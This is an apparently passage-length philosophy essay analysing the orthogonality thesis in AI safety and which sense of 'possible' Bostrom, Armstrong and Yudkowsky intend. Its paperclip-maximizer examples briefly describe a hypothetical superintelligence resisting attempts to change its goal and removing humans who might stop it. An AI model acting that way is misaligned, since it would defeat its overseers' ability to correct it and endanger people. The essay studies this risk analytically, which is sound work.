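# Conceivability, Metaphysical Possibility and Physical Possibility in the Orthogonality Thesis

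## What the orthogonality thesis says

Roughly, the orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence says that an agent's intelligence is independent of its final goals, meaning what it ultimately wants. A highly intelligent agent need not have noble aims, selfish aims, or any other particular aims. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular (hence "orthogonal") axes of a graph on which each point represents a possible agent, and agents can vary freely along both axes. He also wrote that one could "in principle" combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal.

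The thesis serves mostly as a premise in arguments about superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Anyone who worries that such a machine might harm people has to suppose that it could have goals that lead to harm. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a forum for AI safety research, Eliezer Yudkowsky names two practical claims that depend on the thesis: people can build a benevolent AI, and they can also botch the attempt, in which case the AI will not become benevolent on its own. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as the claim that training a machine to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good, or have any built-in aversion to power.

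### Intelligence, final goals and "more or less"

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense than in ordinary speech, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the ends. In an example from Yudkowsky, aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would reason about which policies yield more paperclips, and they would remember to harvest food and eat along the way. Intelligence in the instrumental sense is whatever makes that reasoning go well, and the reasoning is the same whether the reasoner wants the money or just wants paperclips.

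Many philosophers use "rational" for something more demanding. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational, or deficient in some important respect, but an economist typically would not, so long as the person's desires are consistently ordered and the person acts on them. Bostrom sides with the economist and adds that the agent must also be very good at getting what it wants. He also discusses Derek Parfit's harder case of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because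 he uses "intelligence" to cover only planning, and the man could still plan impeccably.

Because the definition of intelligence excludes any judgement about ends, it settles that wanting paperclips is not *in itself* a lack of intelligence. To that extent, it is fair to complain that the definition makes the thesis too easy. But the definition leaves open whether enough skill at prediction and planning brings with it something else that changes what the agent wants, and most of the serious objections to the thesis concern this possibility. A richer definition would not remove the practical worry either. As Yudkowsky points out, an agent able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the energy output of a whole star) has the same power over the world whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

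An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Money is the usual example of an instrumental goal because, as Leonard Dung notes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, people want it for what it buys. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Instrumental goals do depend on intelligence, since a more intelligent agent will see more of the useful means and drop the useless ones.

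The stock example of an agent with a strange final goal is the paperclip maximizer, a highly intelligent agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom gave an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence with this sole aim, one that would resist any attempt to change that aim. The 2012 paper adds a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another that calculates the decimals of pi forever. The danger comes from instrumental reasoning rather than hatred, because an agent that wants ever more paperclips has a use for all the matter it can get, including human bodies, and a reason to remove anyone who might stop it.

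Bostrom says "more or less" because he allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. An agent only counts as *having* a goal if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and that may also take some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, another defender of the thesis, includes similar exceptions in his version, which Myers and Everett quote in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*. His version requires that the goal be of feasible complexity and not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Yudkowsky excludes goals that nobody could pursue at any price, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

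These exceptions are modest. Those about memory and processing power apply to agents of low intelligence, which were not the concern. The rest apply to goals that are self-defeating or contradictory, so they don't exclude a goal such as making paperclips. But because the thesis allows exceptions, a critic can't refute it by finding one more odd pairing of intelligence level and goal that cannot exist. To seriously challenge the thesis, the critic has to rule out a large class of goals for highly intelligent agents, such as all the immoral ones.

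### Hume on belief and desire

Bostrom compares his thesis with an older view about motivation. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone can never move anyone to act. In his example, a merchant uses arithmetic to total his accounts with a customer, but he wants the total only because he has debts to pay and goods to buy. Reasoning about causes and effects works in the same way. It tells us that one thing leads to another, but this doesn't influence us if we are indifferent to both. He concludes that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions", "passions" being Hume's word for desires and emotions. The impulse to act always comes from a passion, and reason only directs it.

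Hume also claimed that no desire is in itself contrary to reason. A desire can rest on a false belief, or lead someone to choose means that will not work, but then the fault lies in the belief. Otherwise the desire is not contrary to reason, even if the person prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Parfit's Tuesday example challenges this claim, but Bostrom does not need it. He borrows only Hume's claim about motivation, so he can grant Parfit that a desire is irrational and still hold that an intelligent agent might have it.

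The modern version of that claim is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief cannot motivate without a desire or similar state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of someone who believes that an antibiotic is the best cure for an infection. She may feel no pull to take it unless she thinks she has the infection and either wants to get better or judges that she ought to. The disputed case is moral belief. Humeans point out that two people can both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet one donates and the other feels no motivation to. Their opponents reply that the two may differ in other beliefs, or that the second person's other motives may outweigh the moral one. The encyclopedia describes the Humean theory as probably still the dominant view, but Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon are among those who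 reject it.

Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis draws support from the Humean theory of motivation but does not presuppose it. The theory would help answer the objection that sufficient intelligence brings certain beliefs, say about what is right, that those beliefs necessarily bring certain motivations, and that sufficient intelligence therefore brings those motivations. If Hume is right, the second step fails, because beliefs do not motivate by themselves. But the Humean theory is contested in moral psychology, and a thesis that rested on it would be only as secure as the theory. Bostrom describes several ways in which orthogonality could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

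One possibility is that the agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs incline it to do. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* predicts that a staunch moral realist, someone who believes in objective moral facts, will reply that moral beliefs would override the desires instead. A realist can say this, but it is a more extreme claim than most philosophers on that side defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the view that grasping what morality requires produces *overriding* motivation.

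Bostrom's next reply to the objection is that an agent's intelligence, however great, may not entail that it acquires the motivating beliefs. The commentary finds this harder to defeat. A machine's designers would presumably want it to form true beliefs, and a machine with badly false beliefs would not get much done, but Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that skill at getting what one wants might not require true beliefs about *morality*.

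Finally, Bostrom suggests that someone might build an extremely intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires. As he says, this saves orthogonality only if the builder could make such a system pursue any given final goal, and that condition is very nearly the thesis itself. If Hume is right, one way of ruling out the paperclip maximizer fails, and if Bostrom's fallbacks are sound, it fails even without Hume. But something else might rule out such an agent, so neither result shows that there could be one.

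### The belief that intelligence brings morality

Defenders of the thesis argue against the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine must become moral. *General purpose intelligence*, a draft of Armstrong's defence of the thesis, gives an informal version of that view, in which an AI that smart "would figure out the right morality" and so everything will be fine.

There is a case for this belief, and Dung presents it before rejecting the belief. Someone who is generally better at reasoning and learning should also be better at moral reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany (Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception), while large parts of the German population did. If intellect helped those scientists recognize that Nazism was wrong, a far greater intellect ought to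 recognize at least as well that killing everyone is wrong. The idea also goes back to Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong knowingly.

The belief is also common outside philosophy. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, and in most of them participants read about an agent of high or low intelligence and then rated how moral it would be. In the most telling studies, Myers and Everett used Bostrom's sense of intelligence, telling participants to think of it only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. They asked separately about moral competence (knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help, to be fair). In one study of 353 people, participants rated the more intelligent agent much higher on competence, which is reasonable, but they also rated it higher on motivation.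 In a follow-up with 362 people, participants read that a breakthrough had sharply raised the agent's intelligence. Their ratings of its moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation when the agent was an AI and by about half a standard deviation when it was a human.

These results show that people *expect* intelligence and good motives to go together, which is weaker than thinking they must. Myers and Everett note that orthogonality is compatible with a positive correlation in practice. More capable models may well behave better at the moment because their developers train them to. A participant with this in mind could rate the smarter machine as more moral without contradicting Bostrom.

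*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) opposes the thesis, calling paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Asking clearly whether such scenarios are also impossible requires some terms from philosophy.

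### Possible worlds, and what a denial commits one to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* starts with a woman, Anne, working at her desk, then widens the scene to the house, the city and eventually everything there is, which is the actual world. Most people think the actual world could have been different. For example, species that survived might have died out, and battles that were won might have been lost. Philosophers call each complete way things could have been a possible world. A claim is *possible* if it is true in at least one possible world and *necessary* if it is true in all of them. The argument here uses possible worlds only to keep track of "could" and "must", so it doesn't depend on whether they exist in any weighty sense.

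"Could" and "must" are also duals, meaning that each is definable from the other with the help of "not". Logicians write □ for "necessarily", ◇ for "possibly" and ¬ for "not", and the relation is

◇P = ¬□¬P

P is possible if and only if it is not necessary that P is false. Let P be "there is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips". Someone who says that P is *not* possible is therefore claiming □¬P, which means that no possible world contains such an agent. That is a strong claim, and it needs a reason why the agent is excluded from every possible world.

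So the two sides have more equal burdens than the debate sometimes suggests. The defender of orthogonality must argue that there is such a world, and the denier must argue that there is none. A person who says only "nobody has shown me that a paperclip maximizer is possible" has not asserted any necessity and needs no such argument, but has also given no reason to think that superintelligent machines will be safe.

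The notation also shows that establishing the orthogonality thesis takes more than refuting the belief that intelligence must bring morality. That belief is a necessity claim: in every possible world, every sufficiently intelligent agent is moral. One possible agent that is highly intelligent and not moral would refute it. The orthogonality thesis asserts a possibility for nearly every pairing of an intelligence level with a goal. The paperclip maximizer, if it is possible, would therefore refute the rival belief but establish only one point on Bostrom's graph. Yudkowsky is explicit that each point needs only "at least one possible agent" in the whole space of designs, even if most designs are unsuited to the goal or nobody would ever want to build the one that suits it.

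This doesn't settle which worlds "all" and "some" refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten ordinary "cannot" sentences, each with a true reading. For example, no one can be both a bachelor and married, nothing can travel faster than light, one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, and Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence shows that he is innocent. These sentences are true for different reasons, and a person can accept "cannot" in one sense while rejecting it in another, about the same thing.

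The meaning of "could" shifts in the same way. Bostrom writes that one *could in principle* combine any intelligence with any goal. The phrase "in principle" sets aside some obstacles, such as cost and lack of know-how, but leaves unclear which obstacles remain. It is therefore also unclear what kind of possibility the phrase expresses and what would show that it holds.

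## Three kinds of possibility and which one each author claims

Bostrom's phrase "in principle" can stand for at least three claims, some much stronger than others. All of them have the same form:

*For every goal G in scope and every level n, it is possible that some agent has intelligence of at least n and final goal G.*

In symbols, with ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is",

∀G ∀n ◇∃x (x has intelligence of at least n, and x has final goal G)

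### One form, three meanings of "possible"

The possibility operator (◇) comes after "for every", so each pairing of a goal with a level of intelligence can occur in a different possible world. The thesis doesn't require a single universe that contains a superintelligence for every goal. Such a universe would be hard to bring about, since a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer, for example, would compete for all the steel.

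The variable n should cover only the levels of intelligence that some agent could reach. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, remarks in a comment on Yudkowsky's entry that there are probably limits on the resources available to any physical system. If those limits also cap intelligence, no agent exists above the cap, and the thesis would fail there for a reason unrelated to goals.

The range of G also has to be specified. Another commenter on the entry argues that if "goals in scope" means the goals that powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology. If it means whatever goals our current understanding of intelligence fails to exclude, the commenter thinks the thesis is probably false, because a better understanding is likely to exclude more. For example, defenders of the thesis already leave out agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and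 they might have to leave out others later. Someone replies in the same discussion that this exclusion doesn't matter, because a friendly machine and a paperclip maximizer both remain in scope. That seems right about circular preferences, but it doesn't settle how to define the scope. To avoid both problems, a defender has to fix the scope beforehand by some feature of the goals themselves, as Armstrong does when he asks for feasible complexity and no reference to the agent's own intelligence.

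Whether a goal and a level of intelligence are compatible can also depend on the agent's environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, on which almost any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in *any* environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing only needs *some* environment. The paper offers counterexamples to the strong thesis and grants that they do not refute the weak one. An environment could upset a pairing by giving the agent a reason to change its goals. For example, Bostrom mentions agents whose goals others can inspect. Such an agent might lose good deals unless it adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal. But a possible world includes the agent's environment, and the form above requires only one suitable world per pairing, so it expresses the weak thesis. Finding an environment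 in which a paperclip maximizer would give up paperclips therefore does not refute it.

On the *coherence reading*, "possible" means free of contradiction. An agent with intelligence of at least n and final goal G is possible in this sense if no one, however well they reasoned, could derive a contradiction from the meaning of that description alone, without using observation.

On the *metaphysical reading*, "possible" means that reality could have been such that the agent exists, perhaps with other laws of nature.

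On the *nomological reading* (from the Greek *nomos*, law), the agent is possible if it could exist under the actual laws of nature, whether or not anyone could build it.

### What follows from what

Whatever is nomologically possible is also metaphysically possible, because a world with the actual laws of nature is a possible world. Whatever is metaphysically possible is also coherent, because a world that fit a description implying a contradiction would make that contradiction true, and no world does that.

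Something metaphysically possible can seem to fail a test of pure reasoning, as in an example from Gareth Evans that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Evans introduced the name "Julius" for whoever in fact invented the zip. Anyone who knows how the name was introduced can rule out, by reasoning alone, that Julius exists but did not invent the zip. Yet Julius could have become a salesperson instead. The problem arises from the way Evans attached the name, and the orthogonality thesis contains no names of that kind.

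The reverse implications do not hold. For example, the laws of nature rule out a spaceship that flies at twice the speed of light. But many philosophers believe that the laws could have been different. If they are right, some possible world contains such a ship, so it is metaphysically possible but nomologically impossible.

Water that is not H2O is coherent but metaphysically impossible. According to Saul Kripke, whose work the encyclopedia describes along with Hilary Putnam's, words such as "water" and "gold" pick out the same kind of stuff in every world we use them to describe. We call the stuff in our rivers "water", and chemists discovered that it is H2O. Someone who imagines a world whose rivers run with a different clear, drinkable liquid has therefore imagined rivers without water. So no possible world contains water that is not H2O, but nobody in 1700 could have worked this out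 by thinking alone. Philosophers call such a truth an *a posteriori necessity*, meaning that it could not have been otherwise but we can learn it only by observation.

A false mathematical conjecture fails on all three readings. In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. For almost two centuries nobody could show that he was wrong. Then in 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin published a counterexample:

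27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The sum that refutes Euler's conjecture comes out the same in every possible world, and anyone with enough patience could have found it in 1769 with pen and paper. The best possible reasoning would have exposed a contradiction in the conjecture even when it seemed coherent.

Mathematics may also contain statements that are coherent but necessarily false. The encyclopedia mentions the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If the hypothesis is true or false but no reasoning could ever discover which, then either it or its denial is such a statement. This is controversial, because ideal reasoners might be able to settle the question even though we can't, or there might be no fact to settle.

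A denier of orthogonality can use any of these examples as a model for the superintelligent paperclip maximizer. It might be like Euler's conjecture, if enough thought would expose a contradiction in it. It might be like water that is not H2O, if intelligence has a hidden nature that excludes such a goal. Or it might be like the spaceship, if no machine that obeys our physics could combine that skill with that goal. Finding a contradiction would refute the thesis on every reading, but finding only a physical obstacle would refute it on the nomological reading alone. A defender who showed that our physics allows a paperclip maximizer would establish that this combination of skill and goal is possible on every reading. Showing only that the maximizer is coherent would establish this just on the weakest reading.

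### What we know and what we can build

*Epistemic possibility* covers whatever a person's knowledge does not exclude. In this sense, a mathematician in 1800 could reasonably have said both "Euler may be right" and "Euler may be wrong". It varies from person to person and shrinks as people learn. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually don't count it as an objective kind of possibility, because it depends on what a particular person knows.

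The corresponding remark about AI, "we know of no law against a paperclip maximizer", is true, but it gives little support to the orthogonality thesis on the nomological reading. On that reading, the thesis claims that no such law exists, which could turn out to be false. The remark would be true even if nobody had ever looked for such a law, and it is compatible with there being one. "Nobody has found a contradiction in it" is similarly weak support for the coherence reading, since people could say the same of Euler's conjecture for a long time before it was disproved.

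Epistemic possibility also does not follow from the objective kinds. In the encyclopedia's example, Fred is innocent of a murder, but committing it would have broken no law of physics. We rule out his guilt only because we know that he did not commit the murder.

Philosophers sometimes use "epistemically possible" in an idealized sense. The encyclopedia's entry on modality counts something as epistemically possible for a person only if *ideal* reasoning from that person's evidence could not rule it out. By that standard, Euler's conjecture was never epistemically possible for anyone. For a reasoner with no evidence, the standard is roughly the same as the coherence reading. But in ordinary talk about AI, "for all we know" refers to people with limited time and ability, so it is safer to keep this ordinary sense separate from the coherence reading.

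*Practical feasibility* is a stronger condition than any of the readings. It depends on who is building, when, and with what money and methods. Passengers can't fly from London to New York in under an hour because nobody has built a plane that fast. The laws of nature allow that speed, since an astronaut on the International Space Station covers the same distance in about twelve minutes. Similarly, engineers might have no technique for giving a machine a particular goal, even though a machine with that goal would break no law of physics.

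### If the laws of nature could not have been different

The spaceship example assumes that the laws of nature could have been different. Necessitarians deny this because they think the actual laws hold in every possible world, which would make faster-than-light travel as impossible as water that is not H2O. If they are right, the metaphysical and nomological readings are equivalent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two arguments for this view, which it calls highly controversial. Sydney Shoemaker holds that a property's causal powers are essential to it. We learn about an object's properties only through their effects on us, and he argues that those effects could not teach us all that we take ourselves to know unless properties had their causal powers necessarily. If attracting other masses is part of what it is to have mass, then no possible world contains an object that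 has mass but does not attract other masses.

The other argument starts from the fact that laws would still hold if many other facts had been different. Even if no emerald has ever decorated a royal crown, one would have if some king had had different taste. But nothing would have outrun light even if there had been more objects, or if the existing ones had moved in other directions. Necessitarians can explain this simply by saying that the law holds in all possible worlds. Their opponents have to say that we count worlds with our laws as closer to our own, which makes the difference between laws and other facts look like a convention. They can reply that the convention is not arbitrary, since the laws reflect pervasive patterns in the history of the world.

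The opponents also point out that we can conceive of bodies that disobey the law of gravitation. A necessitarian may answer that we have really conceived of bodies with a different property, "schmass", which is very similar to mass but follows slightly different laws. Kit Fine replies that the absence of schmass is itself a law of our world, so we have still conceived of a violation of our world's laws.

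Some necessitarians claim only that the laws of nature hold wherever the properties they mention exist. This allows worlds that have schmass instead of mass, and therefore a different physics. The orthogonality thesis requires only that an agent with a certain skill and a certain goal be possible, whatever it is made of, so a superintelligence made of alien matter under alien laws would count. The metaphysical and physical readings are therefore equivalent only if the laws hold in every possible world. The coherence reading stays separate either way, since nobody can discover the laws by reasoning alone.

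### Sorting the exceptions

Defenders of the thesis admit exceptions for very different reasons, some of which bear on only one of the readings. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. His oddest example depends on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent formal system that has a mechanical list of axioms and includes enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the system cannot prove, now called its Gödel statement. Armstrong imagines an agent that reasons like such a system and wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it *would* be if it were more intelligent.

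Armstrong calls this goal mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. He doesn't say why, but presumably it's because the goal picks out a different statement at each level of intelligence. Once an agent is clever enough to prove its original target, the goal refers to a new statement that depends on the agent's increased intelligence. This obstacle is mathematical, so it is the same in every possible world.

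It would be a mistake to exclude the goal just because the agent could never achieve it. Geometers tried for two thousand years to square the circle. Armstrong allows even logically impossible goals, such as disproving *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". He is more liberal here than Yudkowsky, who leaves out contradictory goals. (Armstrong's permissiveness sits badly with his own rough test for having a goal, which is that the agent achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent with an impossible goal never achieves the outcome at all.)

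Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. Such an agent is coherent. He grants that it could start out at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent. Bostrom gives a similar example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, and calls the constraint "dynamical". If the agent had no means of altering itself, it could remain intelligent forever with its desire unmet. The constraint therefore limits how long high intelligence and such a goal can coexist, while the thesis in the form above requires only that they occur together. Armstrong says that he is arguing about possible states and not about free variation over time, so he hardly needed this exclusion.

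Limits on material and time exclude another group. If an agent needs five planets' worth of material to describe its goal, or twenty years each time it checks what the goal is, Armstrong thinks it cannot function as an intelligent being "on any reasonable scale". It might do very well in a world with denser storage and faster signals, so this exception arises on the nomological reading at most. Even on that reading the exception isn't obvious, because light would cross a ball made of five Earths in less than a tenth of a second, and an agent that lived for billions of years could wait twenty years to check its goal. The exclusion makes good sense for machines that people might build but is less convincing as a claim about what physics permits.

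Bostrom's point about memory is partly arithmetic. A memory of k bits has only 2ᵏ different states, so in any world it can distinguish only a limited number of goals. But an unintelligent system can still have vast storage, which may be why Bostrom says only that the pairing "might be impossible". The form above also requires intelligence of *at least* n. When n is low, a brilliant agent with plenty of memory meets the condition, so the limits of dim agents do not produce a counterexample. Bostrom also requires that a goal be connected to how the agent makes decisions, which follows from what it means to have a goal. A machine with "make paperclips" stored in a file that never affects its behavior does not have that goal. This requirement holds on every reading, but it excludes only cases in which the agent never had the goal.

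*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that Bostrom's qualifications, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis. Countless goals are too complex for any given agent's memory and processing power, and the laws of logic and physics make countless others self-undermining. How much the point about complexity weakens the thesis depends on which kind of possibility the thesis claims. For any goal with a finite description, there is no contradiction in an agent with enough memory to hold it, and presumably some possible world contains one. On the coherence and metaphysical readings, then, complexity excludes no goals at the highest levels of intelligence. But if our physics limits how much any agent can store, infinitely many goals are impossible on the nomological reading, and "more or less any" cannot be a claim about the number of goals. A defender then has to restrict the thesis's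 scope as Armstrong does.

An author's exceptions are also a clue to what the author means by "could". Armstrong sets aside goals that take too much material to write down. He would have no reason to do this if he were claiming only coherence, so he seems to have had real machines in mind from the start.

### What Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky claim

Bostrom uses several different expressions for possibility within a few pages. He begins with what we can imagine: "one can easily conceive of" an AI that wants only to count grains of sand. He then says that each point on his graph represents a "logically possible artificial agent", apart from some weak constraints. In the thesis itself this becomes "could in principle". Finally, the paper's fourth footnote says that the thesis implies that most any combination is logically possible, but not that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence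 an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. The footnote separates the thesis from practical feasibility. (Bostrom does make a claim about feasibility as well, that a sand-counting AI would be easier to create than one with humanlike values, but this is an addition to the thesis.)

"Logically possible" can mean several things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard definition is consistency with the laws of logic. Taken strictly, that would make the thesis almost trivial, because "x is superintelligent and x wants only paperclips" has the form "x is F and x is G", which contains no logical contradiction. "x is a bachelor and x is married" is also consistent in this sense until we add the definition of "bachelor". Bostrom surely means more than this. If we add the meanings of the words, we get the coherence reading. But some philosophers use "logically possible"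 broadly to mean metaphysically possible, and nothing in his paper rules that out.

The coherence reading fits his wording best but fits his purpose less well. He wants to warn readers about systems that are "very powerful and able to exert strong influence on the world", and an agent that could exist only under a different physics has no influence on our world.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, changes the wording somewhat. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* prints the old and new passages together. The book keeps "logically possible" but replaces the description of the constraints as "weak" with the remark that "some qualifications could be added". Its statement of the thesis keeps "could in principle" but drops the words about axes along which possible agents "can freely vary". This is a small improvement, since "freely vary" suggests that an agent changes over time.

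The sand-counting passage also changed, from "one can easily conceive of" to "there is nothing paradoxical about", in the version excerpted in HotAir's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014). The website Afflictor, which excerpted the same piece, describes it as Bostrom's own adaptation of the book for *Slate*. The new phrase describes the agent itself rather than what someone can imagine, so it states the coherence reading more directly, but it makes no stronger claim about physics.

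At least one early commentator read the book this way. *Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online reading group, quotes John Danaher's view that the paperclip maximizer "seems to be logically consistent". Danaher supports this by asking whether we can't imagine such a machine.

Armstrong is more explicit about the kind of possibility he means. In *General purpose intelligence*, he replaces Bostrom's thesis with a restricted one, that high-intelligence agents "can exist" with more or less any final goals, subject to some exclusions. He distinguishes two senses of "can exist", that such agents could exist in theory and that we could build them, assuming we can build an AI at all.

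His argument uses a third sense that falls between these two. He starts with idealized agents such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power, and admits that they are impossible in practice. He then turns to agents that "could actually exist in our world", whether or not we could build them. This is the nomological sense, which he classes as theoretical. In his abstract, he blurs the distinction further by listing AIXI among the agents that can exist "in our universe", although he later says that no computer could run it.

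Armstrong says that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, only make it more likely. He argues for a weaker claim about those agents, that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on what their final goals could be.

Yudkowsky calls the thesis an assertion about "the logical design space of possible cognitive agents". A design here is something like a computer program, which can exist as a mathematical object even if no universe has room for the computer it needs. In its weak form, his thesis is only that this space contains an agent that pursues the goal. This suggests the coherence reading or the metaphysical one.

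But he also says he means orthogonality to be "empirically-true-in-practice", and his strong form says the agent need not be complicated, twisted or inefficient. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page on the website for his later book with Nate Soares, describes an agent like this that wants only tiny cubes, understands itself fully, can rewrite itself freely, and has no flaw in its predictive understanding of the world.

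Christiano pressed Yudkowsky on whether the thesis allows agents with unlimited computing power. If it does, the thesis is fairly safe, because even a brute-force search would count as powerful. If "can exist" means physical possibility, resources are probably limited and the agent has to use them efficiently. Yudkowsky then proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about equally sophisticated in its technology. This is a quantitative claim about nomological possibility. Yudkowsky had put 99 percent confidence in the thesis, which Christiano thought "clearly crazy" on the physical reading. If the paperclip maximizer needed to be only half as efficient, Christiano would call the thesis "very likely", but he still thought 99 percent was far too high. Both think the agent is probably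 possible, but they disagree about how sure anyone can be once physics limits the resources.

| Text | Wording | Reading it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2012, on the sand-counter | "easily conceive" | Coherence, as far as someone can tell by imagining |
| Bostrom, 2012, graph and fourth footnote | "logically possible", not "practically easy" | Coherence, or metaphysical if "logically" is broad |
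| Bostrom, 2012 and 2014, the thesis itself | "could in principle" | Unsettled |
| Bostrom, 2014, as adapted for *Slate* | "nothing paradoxical" | Coherence |
| Armstrong, *General purpose intelligence* | can exist "in theory" | Coherence or metaphysical for AIXI, then nomological for agents in "our world" |
| Armstrong, *General purpose intelligence* | "we could build" | Practical feasibility |
| Yudkowsky, weak form | "logical design space" | Coherence or metaphysical |
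| Yudkowsky, strong form and efficiency test | "empirically-true-in-practice" | Nomological |

It can be just as hard to tell which kind of possibility a critic means. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* presents the thesis as a claim about what could happen "in theory", but objects only that the scenarios based on it are unrealistic. An unrealistic scenario can still be coherent, metaphysically possible and even compatible with the laws of nature. The paper's evidence about evolved organisms would count against the nomological reading only if it extended to every agent our physics allows, including those that did not evolve.

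## Does imagining a paperclip maximizer show that one is possible?

Many people first accept the orthogonality thesis because they can picture a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips. The picture seems to make sense, so it seems that there could be such a machine. As an argument for the metaphysical reading, this becomes:

1. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is metaphysically possible.
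3. So a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is metaphysically possible.

This argument is a reconstruction, because Bostrom does not make it himself. He remarks that one can easily conceive of such an AI while warning readers not to expect humanlike motives in machines. In the same passage, he quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science fiction magazines, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had probably never asked whether a giant insect would find a human woman attractive. Bostrom uses the paperclip maximizer as an illustration for readers who might make the same mistake about machines. He argues for the thesis in the next section of his paper, without mentioning imagination. His argument is that a search for the best plans can serve any goal, so skill at searching does not determine the goal.

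Still, readers often treat the illustration as support for the thesis. The argument above is valid, but "conceivable" has several meanings, and the argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning.

### What "conceivable" can mean

The best-known modern defense of a premise like the second one comes from the debate about consciousness. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks readers to conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but in which nobody is conscious. He argues that because such a world is conceivable, it is possible, and so materialism is false. Critics reply that plenty of things are conceivable but impossible. Chalmers agrees that this is true for some meanings of "conceivable", and he draws three distinctions to find a meaning for which everything conceivable is possible.

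Conceivability can be prima facie or ideal. A claim is prima facie conceivable for someone if they cannot rule it out by reasoning alone when they first consider it. It is ideally conceivable if even the best possible reasoning could not rule it out. In Chalmers's examples, "2 + 2 = 5" is neither, and a flying pig is almost certainly both. The denial of a complicated theorem is prima facie conceivable for most people, but not ideally conceivable if the theorem has a proof.

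The paperclip maximizer is prima facie conceivable for nearly everyone who hears of it. But a combination can contain a contradiction even when each part is consistent on its own, as in a puzzle that José Benardete published in 1964. Suppose you are alive at noon and can be killed only by one of infinitely many grim reapers. One will kill you at 1:00 if you are still alive, another at 12:30, another at 12:15, and so on, each due half as long after noon as the one before. Each reaper seems conceivable, and combining them in one story seems harmless. Yet you cannot be alive at any moment after noon, because some reaper was due before then, and no reaper can have killed you, because an earlier one would already have done it.

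In the same way, we may be able to conceive of a superintelligence, and of an agent that wants only paperclips, but not of one agent that is both. People who think that enough understanding changes what an agent wants are claiming that a conflict appears only when we combine the two ideas.

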